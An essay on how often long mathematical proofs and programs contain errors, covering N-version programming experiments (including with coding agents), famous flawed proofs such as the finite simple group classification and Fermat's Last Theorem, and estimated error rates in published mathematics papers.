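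Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of them in more than one program. For example, one condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. A shared teacher can't explain such coincidences, because every fault found in more than one program occurred at both universities.

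They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as with the hard errors in the table. Alternatively, compilers and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. A rough calculation fits the second explanation. The programs averaged 554 lines, so Panko's rates for code imply between 11 and 28 errors in each first draft. Fewer than two faults per program remained, so the students and their compilers had probably removed 85% to 94% of the errors, and half of the remaining faults were shared. If this is typical, careful self-checking makes the remaining errors more alike, and a second, equally careful worker is less useful than the usual formula predicts.

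The students spent an average of 27 hours on debugging and testing, more than on reading the specification and writing the program combined. They were also not overconfident, although Panko's account suggests they would be. Among the 21 who estimated their program's reliability, the median estimate was 95%, while the programs averaged 99.93%.

Voting still helped, cutting the average failure rate from about 700 in a million for a single program to about 40 in a million for a majority of three. But the published failure rates imply that the majority would have failed only about once in a million if the programs had failed independently.

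### The dispute about independence

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. Avizienis (1990) wrote in *Software Fault Tolerance* that the method includes diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating teams, meant to make their work as independent as possible. The critics said that Knight and Leveson had followed a casual classroom process, with a small problem and too little testing. In a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

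In 1990 or shortly before, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't settle whether programs fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. In their own programs, some of the faults that did so were in apparently unrelated parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined these faults in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's had tested independence and also rejected it.

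They also argued that the UCLA rules could make programs more alike. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms so that the programs would produce intermediate results a computer could compare. Knight and Leveson's specification stated only what the program had to do. Maskelyne's shared rules of calculation involved the same trade-off.

Knight and Leveson have the better case on whether failures are independent, since their critics had no comparable test. But they studied only one small problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Their evidence is about programs, but the students' mistakes were largely mathematical, such as an incomplete list of cases or a false belief about angles. A proof's author and referees could plausibly share such mistakes.

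Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that separate programs are independent enough for the most demanding uses. Showing by testing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take billions of runs. Knight and Leveson's million runs took several hundred hours of computer time for each program.

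### The same test with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

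Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

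Three-program voting reduced the agents' average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, a factor of three, compared with a factor of about 18 for the students. The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students', but their failures overlapped so much that voting removed a smaller share of them. When two of the three programs made the circle mistake, they outvoted the third. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as one possible reason for the shared failures. They also trace some failures to the specification, which is unclear about how to compare angles that are almost exactly at a limit. They ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so another run might give different numbers.

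## Very long proofs, case by case

Knight and Leveson could compare their students' programs with a reference program, but a new proof has no such reference. For the best-known proofs, though, we know how long each error lasted, who found it, and whether the theorem was true anyway.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A finite group breaks down into simple groups roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families that resemble groups of matrices, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Han's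 *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) puts it at nearly 20,000 pages, and nobody seems to have an exact count.

The proof assumes that some simple group is missing from the list and takes the smallest such group. Every simple group inside it must then be on the list. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in a 255-page paper, that every simple group except the cyclic ones has an even number of elements. The missing group therefore contains an involution, an element that gives the identity when applied twice. In 1954 Richard Brauer had suggested studying the centralizer of an involution, the smaller group formed by the elements that commute with it. From the centralizer, people could try to reconstruct the whole group and find either a known group or a contradiction.

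Different kinds of centralizer led to different cases, which different people worked on. Most cases did not depend on each other directly, but every case relied on the list being complete for smaller groups, so a group overlooked in one case could have invalidated others.

*FormaTheoria* (2026), a project led from Tsinghua University, has mapped part of this structure. Han reports that formalizing the proof of one theorem on the way to the classification, from 1,037 pages of books and papers, produced 30,298 formal statements, and that the longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. The proof is therefore much wider than it is deep. This limits how many successive steps an error can affect, but it doesn't make the theorem safer, since the theorem is left unproved if any statement it depends on is false.

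#### The case that nobody had finished

Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete. He believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups, which resemble the smallest groups of matrices over number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Mason had written a long manuscript but never finished it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages.

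For 21 years, the proof of the theorem was missing a part longer than most complete proofs. Specialists came to know about the gap, but many mathematicians went on citing the classification as proved. Referees could not have caught it, because no paper on the quasithin case had been published. That case turned out to contain no new simple groups.

A smaller omission came from a wrong value for the Schur multiplier of the sporadic group M22. This number determines how many covers M22 has, where a cover is a larger group that becomes M22 when one ignores a small central part. Burgoyne and Fong gave the multiplier as 3 in 1966 and corrected it to 6 in 1968, but Pierre Mazet showed in 1979 that it is 12. The people working on the classification had to consider every cover that could appear in the centralizer of an involution, and the earlier mistake had led them to leave some out. Koichiro Harada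 and Ronald Solomon treated the missing case in 2008 and again found no new group.

The correct number had been in print for almost thirty years by then. After an early result is corrected, later work that used it keeps the error unless somebody follows up each use.

#### Axiom's counterexamples

On 26 October 2026 Axiom, a start-up, announced that its AI agents had formalized the whole classification in Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that it had to resolve. Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, a running list of flawed proofs, says the accompanying paper gives counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. If these are mostly the same items, most of the noteworthy errors were false statements, which are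 worse than missing steps.

The most serious one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, defines O(G), for any finite group G, as the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is normal if conjugating it by any element of the group leaves it unchanged.) G is unbalanced if it has an involution t with centralizer C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G). The theorem lists the possible sources of this behaviour.

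The alternating group A7, which consists of the even rearrangements of seven objects, is a small example. It is simple, so O(A7) contains only the identity. Take the involution that swaps objects 1 and 2 and also swaps 3 and 4. Its centralizer has 24 elements, of which the identity and the two rotations of objects 5, 6 and 7 form a normal subgroup of size 3. A7 is therefore unbalanced. Normal subgroups of odd size like this one make it harder to reconstruct a group from a centralizer, so the classification required determining exactly where they can occur.

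Axiom had based this part of its formalization on a 1986 work by John Walter. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Walter's proof relied on the claim that a certain operation, applied to any group in a family, always leads to another group in that family. The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49). The operation leads from it to a group that Walter had explicitly excluded from the family because 7 is a Mersenne prime.

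The exclusion follows from a short calculation in PSL₂(q), the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 over a number system with q elements, where a matrix and its negative count as the same. When q is odd, the centralizer of an involution has q − 1 or q + 1 elements, whichever is divisible by 4. For q = 49 it has 48 elements, which leaves room for an odd piece of size 3. For q = 7 it has 8, a power of two, so there is no odd piece. The same is true for every Mersenne prime q, because q + 1 is a power of two, so group theorists often treat these cases separately. Raising every matrix entry in PSL₂(49) to the seventh power is a symmetry of order two, and it fixes every element of a copy of PSL₂(7). Walter's operation was probably of this kind.

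So one false claim did bear on the classification, and Walter's proof doesn't work as published, but the Unbalanced Group Theorem is still true. According to Huxiu, Axiom could have borrowed an argument from the later, second-generation proof, but that would have meant formalizing a lot of new material. It consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, and a new route emerged from a theory Solomon published in 1976. Axiom's system then proved the missing ingredient, a new result named "Preservation of simple tops". Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel has checked every logical step of the finished proof.

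Lyons and Solomon helped with the repair, which suggests that they accept the counterexample. Cook, who is not part of the project, also writes that the 1986 proof was flawed but the theorem is correct. However, Axiom itself produced the count of 34 and judged most of the other errors to be minor. Huxiu's article is openly promotional, and Ken Ono, the mathematician whose emotional reaction it describes, contributed to the project. Axiom has promised to release its full list of errata, which would let other group theorists judge each item.

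Taken at face value, 34 noteworthy errors in 15,000 pages is about one per 440 pages. The true rate is probably higher, because the agents' initial plan drew on only 139 works, and they may never have examined many of the other pages. Even at one per 440 pages, the chance of writing 15,000 pages without a noteworthy error would be about one in 600 trillion. These errors also remained after the authors, the referees and forty years of readers had gone through the text.

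#### The second-generation proof

Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon had long wanted a proof that one person could read in one place. The encyclopaedia article *Classification of finite simple groups* describes their series of books as a simplified and revised version of the proof that is still being published gradually. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the whole series should be about 5,000 pages long.

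The series also needed corrections. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, last updated in March 2022, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 people by name, including Thompson, for finding errors. Some entries only fix a reference to the wrong book.

The second proof is a valuable check on the first, but only a partly independent one. All three of its original authors had worked on the first proof, and it uses Aschbacher and Smith's volumes for the quasithin groups. The same few people also keep serving as advisers. *FormaTheoria* thanks Lyons and Solomon for their help, and Axiom's team consulted them about Walter's error. If that error had been found thirty years later, there might have been nobody left who knew where to look for another route.

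### The four-colour theorem

Kempe's faulty 1879 proof took about eight pages. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890.

Kempe assumed that some maps need five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. He showed that some country in it has at most five neighbours. Without that country, the map needs only four colours. If the neighbours use three colours or fewer, the removed country can have an unused one.

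Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of all the countries that can be reached from it by stepping only through red and blue countries. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it frees red for the missing country. If it does, the chain separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. The green-yellow chain that starts at the green neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping its colours frees green.

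This part of the argument is correct, but the next case, a country with five neighbours, contains an error. One colour appears twice among the neighbours, and Kempe made two colour swaps at once. Each swap is safe on its own, but the first can change the barrier that made the second safe. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries in which doing both gives two adjacent countries the same colour. He also showed that a single swap is enough to prove that five colours always suffice.

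Peter Guthrie Tait had published a different proof in 1880, so for about a decade the theorem had two separate proofs, both wrong. Tait assumed that on a certain kind of map one can always walk along the borders and visit every corner exactly once. Julius Petersen pointed out in 1891 that nobody had proved this, and in 1946 William Tutte found a map with 46 corners where it is impossible.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976 by reducing it to nearly 2,000 configurations, which they checked with over a thousand hours of computer time. People also checked hundreds of pages of diagrams by hand. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40% of one part of the proof for his thesis and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas later tried to verify the proof, gave up,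 and published their own in 1997, with 633 configurations. Georges Gonthier formalized a version of their proof in 2005.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998 that consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

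The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They ran seminars on the proof for years, and in 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. They could not certify it, because they had no way to check all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

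Even after the referees understood the argument, they had too much left to check. Hales responded by starting to formalize his proof, and he and a large team finished in 2014. The Kepler conjecture is true, and the errors found along the way could be repaired.

An earlier proof, which Wu-Yi Hsiang announced in 1990 and published in 1993, fared worse. Hales and others argued that it left essential cases unproved, but Hsiang stood by it. Few people now have a reason to settle the argument, because another proof exists.

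### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles announced in June 1993 that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. He had worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret. Six referees divided up the manuscript of about 200 pages. In August, one of them, Nick Katz, asked a question about the section he was checking that Wiles could not answer satisfactorily.

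Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain group and extended a recent method to get it, but the extension didn't work in the generality he needed. Katz didn't notice the problem earlier that year when he heard Wiles go through this part of the argument in a lecture course. Katz caught it only when, as a referee, he had to justify each line to himself.

Wiles worked on the gap for about a year, joined in early 1994 by his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he saw that an approach he had abandoned years before would work if he combined it with the one that had failed. The proof, published in 1995, takes up about 130 pages in two papers, the shorter one by Taylor and Wiles together.

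Wiles eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but his original 1993 argument failed, and repairing it took a new idea. For a year he didn't know whether he would find one. If he hadn't, we would now probably remember 1993 as another failed attempt.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture says that if a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, then c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. For example, in 5 + 27 = 32 the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Their product is 30, so c is slightly larger, which is unusual.

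Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012, in four papers totalling more than 500 pages. It uses a theory he had developed largely alone, and for years hardly anyone outside his circle claimed to understand it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in March 2018 and afterwards wrote that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper has a gap that small changes cannot repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating objects that he keeps distinct as identical. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021, after he had withdrawn from the editorial decision. Most number theorists outside his circle do not accept the proof.

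Both sides agree on which step matters but disagree about whether it is a gap. Further refereeing is unlikely to help, since the journal's referees accepted the step and Scholze and Stix rejected it. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* mentions formalization in a proof assistant as a proposed way to settle the dispute, because it would require Mochizuki's supporters to write out the disputed step in full. Nobody else has needed the theory in their own work, so it has had little of the indirect testing that widely used methods get.

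### Accepted results that were false

Irvine Baker's 1970 paper on entire functions was only a few pages long. It concerned transcendental entire functions, which take complex numbers to complex numbers, are smooth everywhere and are not polynomials. The exponential function is an example. Baker's argument implied that, for any two regions of the plane that have no holes and do not overlap, either the set of all points that the function sends into the first region or the set of all points that it sends into the second must be disconnected. Julien Duval noticed a flaw, and in 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith constructed a function for which both sets are connected. They also listed the other papers that the error affects, since people had reused the argument in generalizations for decades.

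An older case comes from algebra. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a claim that a certain obstruction vanishes for every infinite sequence of algebraic objects that settles down in a suitable sense. Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002 and noted that many people had known and used the result. A few years later Roos showed that the result is true with one extra condition. Most settings that people work in satisfy this condition.

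The logician and geometer Vladimir Voevodsky had a similar experience. In 1998, Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample to a theorem that Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1989. Simpson had not found the mistake in their proof, and Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013, when he found the error himself. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, he later wrote that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it looks like arguments known to be correct.

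### Why so many of the theorems held up

The table compares some of these errors, with one example from cryptography.

| Faulty argument | Length | Time until someone found the error | Is the result true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, 1879 | 8 pages | 11 years | yes |
| Roos, 1961 | a few pages | 41 years | not as stated |
| Baker, 1970 | a few pages | 48 years | no |
| Walter, 1986 | a monograph | 40 years | yes |
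| Wiles, 1993 | about 200 pages | 2 months | yes |
| Security proof for the OCB2 cipher, 2004 | one paper | 14 years | no |

In these six cases, a proof's length had little to do with how long an error in it lasted. Wiles had six referees who knew his proof was attracting worldwide attention, while Baker's few pages had readers who mostly wanted to use the conclusion. Six cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that how soon an error is found depends more on how carefully people read the proof than on its length.

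The big theorems held up partly because people had good evidence for them before anyone had a proof. By 1993 computers had confirmed Fermat's claim for every exponent up to four million. Nobody had ever drawn a map that needed five colours or found a denser way to stack balls than the one Kepler described. Mathematicians discovered 21 sporadic groups between 1965 and the mid-1970s, and none since, despite much searching. When a proof of such a claim fails, the claim is usually still likely to be true. Roos and Baker made general statements about strange objects that are hard to construct, so there were few examples to test those statements against.

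Another reason is that authors often prove more than they need. They state a lemma in whatever generality is convenient and then use it in only a few cases, so a counterexample may lie outside those cases, or a weaker version may be enough. In 2005 Aschbacher defended the classification with a stronger form of this idea. He wrote that the proof virtually certainly contains an error, but that the probability that any particular error can't easily be corrected is virtually zero, so the theorem is almost certainly true.

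Axiom's findings confirm his first point and are consistent with the second. But the conclusion depends on how close to zero that second probability is. If each of the 34 noteworthy errors had had a 2% chance of being fatal, the theorem would have had only an even chance of surviving them all. So 34 repairs out of 34 aren't enough to show whether the proof was very safe or lucky. Walter's error was also not easy to correct, since it took a new theorem and the help of two people who had been there at the time.

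Several results survived errors because they could be proved another way. Besides Walter's result, which had two routes around the error, this happened with work by Norbert Roby on which part of modern geometry depends. Lidovky.cz's *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu. Naštěstí se dala opravit* reports that Roby forgot to copy a symbol from one line of a 1965 proof to the next, as Shanks had lost a zero. Antoine Chambert-Loir noticed the error in 2024, and a somewhat newer proof by other means turned out to be sound. Bernstein dates the paper to 1976 and quotes the judgement that the lemma itself seems to be false. The two early proofs of the four-colour theorem used different methods and both were wrong, so a second proof is good evidence only if somebody has checked it as well.

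Heavy use is a weaker safeguard than mathematicians tend to assume. It exposes an error if the false result leads to a conclusion that someone can see is wrong. Mathematicians usually apply the classification by checking a property for every group on the list. If a group were missing, nobody would check it, and nothing would look wrong. Many people used Roos's result for 41 years without trouble, presumably because it was true in the cases they cared about.

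The cipher in the table, OCB2, became an international encryption standard on the basis of a security proof. Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof in 2018 and used it to build practical attacks. This case is more worrying because people who implemented the cipher relied on the theorem but had no reason to read the proof, and the cipher worked normally until someone attacked it. Bernstein also lists a 2007 proof for XCB, a disk-encryption scheme, in which two teams independently found an error in 2024.

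Some results have not been recovered. Bernstein records theorems from 1994, 1999 and 2005, all in leading journals, that their authors later withdrew because they could no longer prove them. Semyon Alesker wrote that he did not know whether his was true. In another case, in 2022, a group of physicists and mathematicians found an error in a 2010 proof by Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio, who were both in the group. The error put several established results in quantum information theory in doubt, but two new proofs of the 2010 result appeared in 2024.

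The famous cases also make long proofs look more reliable than they are, because flawed proofs are mostly remembered only if they were repaired. Authors who find a fatal gap before publication don't publish, and nobody counts those attempts. A long proof that has been in print for decades has already survived this selection, so its record is weak evidence of how often a newly finished proof of the same length is right.

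## How often published proofs are wrong, and what referees check

Famous proofs can't be used to estimate how often published proofs are wrong, because they aren't a random sample. Someone has to read a set of ordinary papers carefully and record every serious mistake, which very few people have done for mathematics. Other estimates are guesses, or come from counting printed corrections or running language models over thousands of papers.

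### One careful reviewer

George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes short reviews of new mathematics articles. According to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, he was one of the few reviewers who read the papers carefully. In the early 1990s Lamport went through the 51 reviews Bergman had written by then. He counted a paper as wrong if it contained an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct, but he didn't count mistakes that were easy to fix. Seventeen of the 51 papers, a third, were wrong. Eight had incorrect results, and the other nine had errors only in a proof.

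So 16% of the papers had an incorrect result. In his talks, Lamport had confused this figure with the share of papers that had errors, which was a third, and he withdrew the claim in 2019. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) reports that, across all 84 reviews, 28 papers had errors, again a third, and 11 had incorrect results, or 13%.

If the papers Bergman reviewed were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be 22% to 47% for the first 51 and 24% to 44% for all 84. But they all came from his own area, ring theory. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should differ much, though he has no data on them. He also finds it reassuring that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 with errors both times. However, the second time he counted a borderline review as error-free in order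 to get the same number, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The true rate among these papers is probably higher than a third. Bergman was a single reader, and reviewers in the trials with planted errors found less than a third of the errors. Two of the papers that Lamport counted as error-free only corrected mistakes from Bergman's earlier reviews, and leaving them out raises the rate to 17 of 49.

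The literature is a serial chain with whole papers as the steps, so an error in one paper can make later ones wrong. Two of the eight papers with incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. A referee who checked every inference in those two papers could still have passed them, unless he also checked the papers they cited. Bernstein lists a more recent example from January 2025, in which Daniel Litt described how an attempt to prove a conjecture ran into one wrong published paper after another.

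### The remark about half of all proofs

Mathematicians sometimes repeat a remark, attributed to an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that half of all published proofs are wrong. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* takes it from Richard Hamming, who wrote in 1998 that Ralph Boas had said it while editing the journal. In Hamming's version, most new results are true but the proofs are "perhaps half the time plain wrong".

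Estimates that about half of proofs are flawed go back decades. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, cite a 1972 article by Philip Davis for the claim that half of published proofs contain errors. In a 1983 book, Gila Hanna reports an unnamed former editor's remark that about half of the proofs "were incomplete and/or contained errors", although the theorems were essentially true. Michael de Villiers repeated the remark in a 1990 article, which is quoted in a reader's comment under The Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?*

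All three versions may go back to something Boas said, but none is backed by a count. They also differ in meaning. Almost every published proof is incomplete in the strict sense, since authors leave out routine steps, so half would be a low figure for "incomplete" and a very high one for "plain wrong". In the 1990 wording, the proofs appear in *Mathematical Reviews*, which prints reviews, so somebody garbled it. The remark is consistent with Bergman's reviews, in which proofs are wrong more often than theorems, but it can't support any particular number. Another informal guess is much lower. The same essay quotes a mathematician friend of the researcher Anders Sandberg who estimated that about 1% of papers are badly flawed.

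### Corrections in print

Joseph Grcar (2013) counted how often journals publish corrections to papers. According to Frans and Kosolosky, he found significantly lower correction rates in mathematics than in other fields, but they doubt that mathematicians make fewer mistakes. Grcar pointed out that mathematics journals rarely have policies inviting corrections, and that some privately advise authors to post corrections on their own websites.

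Readers who find an error can also have trouble publishing a correction. Theodore Hill found counterexamples to claims in a 2006 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. The journal printed a correction, but by Hill's account it omitted many of the flaws and added a new mathematical error, even though he had sent a counterexample to the new claim. More than two years later he was still trying to publish his counterexamples.

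The number of published corrections depends heavily on whether journals want to print them. Retractions are an even worse guide to how often proofs are wrong, because an author can correct a theorem on a website without retracting the paper.

### Papers read by language models

Language models can look for errors in far more papers than Bergman could read. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated system built with GPT-5 and Claude on tens of thousands of mathematics papers from a public archive. The system tries to prove a paper's theorem independently, compares the two proofs and assigns a verdict such as "both correct", "paper incomplete", "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong".

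It reported errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis and 6.1% of 3,720 on category theory, an abstract branch of algebra. Across the five fields in Rivin's table, it flagged about 10% of 49,000 papers. But Rivin's numbers are inconsistent. He gives the total as 37,000 papers in one place and 65,000 in another. His discussion gives the error rate in category theory as 0%, as does his online abstract, based on only 93 papers. The rate for geometric topology is 3.6% of 446 papers in the table and 6.5% of 13,209 in the abstract.

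More seriously, Rivin doesn't report how often people confirmed the flags. The system found fault with seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but in four of them the verdict was "both wrong", so its own proof had failed as well. One of these four concerns which infinite sums of powers of x have a finite expression. The counterexample uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and Rivin writes that the gaps between them are unbounded, but every gap is 1 or 2. The sum does have a finite expression, so the example may still refute Euler's statement, but a careful reader would have caught this error.

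Such counts can depend heavily on the model used. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three models the full text of articles from eight journals, and all three flagged most of them as containing "clear errors". One model flagged almost every article. The choice of model affected the result much more than the journal did. A manual check of some of the claims found that a few were wrong, some identified real but trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point, and others were plausible.

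The measured error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 published AI papers and found at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, with mathematical mistakes the most common kind. It found potentially substantive mistakes in only 24–36% of papers, depending on where they appeared.

Models also miss errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. With a single request per paper, the model found just over half of them, and a person checked every grade. Errors bad enough to cause a retraction are probably easier to find than most.

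A flag rate of 10% is therefore consistent with very different true error rates. If 20% of papers have a serious error and the model catches half of them with no false alarms, it flags 10% of papers. If only 5% have a serious error and the model still catches half of them, but also flags 8% of the sound papers, it again flags about 10%.

### Counts that people confirmed

Castillo-Ramirez, who confirmed five mistakes in a few dozen papers, did the checking himself but chose papers that interested him. A larger team, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), studied 50 recent papers from a leading journal in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They spent ten months translating the statements of the main theorems, but not the proofs, into Lean by hand. They then had two language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, compare each translation with the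 paper, and reviewed the findings themselves.

Seven of the 50 theorems (14%) were false as printed because the authors had left out an assumption. Most of the omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound on a probability that is always above zero. The bound is a constant times another number times the logarithm of a quantity ℓ, so it is zero when ℓ is 1, and the theorem fails. The authors obviously meant ℓ to be at least 2. Lamport wouldn't have counted such slips, since he left out mistakes that were easy to correct.

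With the assumptions restored, at least 40 of these 50 difficult recent theorems are true. By 2 October 2026 people had submitted Lean proofs of those 40, mostly produced with AI. The other ten have no formal proof yet, which is no sign that they are false. The result doesn't conflict with Bergman's 13%, because some of the published proofs may be wrong even though the theorems are true. Browning and colleagues mostly chose theorems that are easy to state in Lean, which may have affected the share proved.

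In another 11 of the 50, the models found mistakes in the team's own Lean translation, which experts had written and other team members had reviewed in depth.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found an even higher error rate in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark for language models. The benchmark originally had 350 problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians, with definite answers that a computer can check. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported in June that the institute had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

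This 42% rate is for short pieces of work by specialists, which other specialists had already checked. Epoch AI had also offered rewards for finding errors. The rate may be higher than the rate for papers because each problem has a single answer, so a slip almost anywhere spoils the result, as in Shanks's sum, while a theorem often survives a faulty proof. The problems were also unpublished, so nobody outside the project had tried to build on them. But the rate also comes from an unusually thorough search, in which models and then people examined every problem, and few journal papers get that much attention.

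| Who counted | What they examined | What counted as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84 papers in ring theory | serious false statement in a proof or result | 33% |
| Lamport | the same 84 papers | false result | 13% |
| Browning and colleagues | 50 theorems from a leading journal | theorem false as printed | 14% |
| Rivin | about 49,000 papers | any flag from the system | 10% |
| Epoch AI | 350 problems with one answer each | problem that needed correction or removal | 42% |

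No two rows with different authors measure the same thing. Bergman's reviews are the best evidence on serious errors in ordinary papers, because a competent person read each paper and a second person applied a definition that excludes trivial mistakes. They suggest that, in one field, very roughly one paper in three has a wrong proof, and about half that share or less has a wrong result.

### Do longer papers contain more errors?

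None of these counts shows whether longer papers are wrong more often. Lamport doesn't sort Bergman's papers by length, and Rivin's rates are by field. Epoch AI changed or removed 38% of its hardest problems and 43% of the rest, but a hard problem isn't necessarily a long one. *To Err Is Human* reports that the average number of flagged mistakes per paper at one AI conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but this may be because the papers became longer.

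In theory, longer proofs should be more likely to contain an error. Suppose that Bergman's papers averaged 20 pages and that errors are equally likely on every page. If a third of the papers have an error, there is about one serious error every 50 pages, and a 100-page paper has an 87% chance of containing at least one. For the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom counted only one noteworthy error per 440 pages. Axiom defined errors differently and probably undercounted them, so this doesn't show that authors write long proofs more carefully, but it does show that nobody can safely extrapolate from short papers to very long ones.

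Bergman's reviews are public, so anyone could check whether the longer papers were wrong more often, but 84 papers are too few to settle it. Suppose the papers in the longer half were twice as long as those in the shorter half. If errors were spread evenly over pages, we would expect about 10 faulty papers in the shorter half and 18 in the longer. But if length made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in twelve.

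Refereeing might make the effect of length stronger. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that referees spend eight to ten hours on a paper on average. Ten hours is half an hour per page for a 20-page paper, but three minutes per page for a 200-page paper. Some referees spend far longer on a long paper, but probably not ten times longer.

### What referees verify

Editors disagree about how much a referee should check. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals, and 11 answered. Frans and Kosolosky report that five wanted referees to check all the proofs in detail and six wanted them to check some. With so few answers, the split means little. One of the five who wanted a full check added that it was already good to find a referee who checked some of the proofs. Some mathematicians told the same researchers that correctness is the author's responsibility,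 not the referee's.

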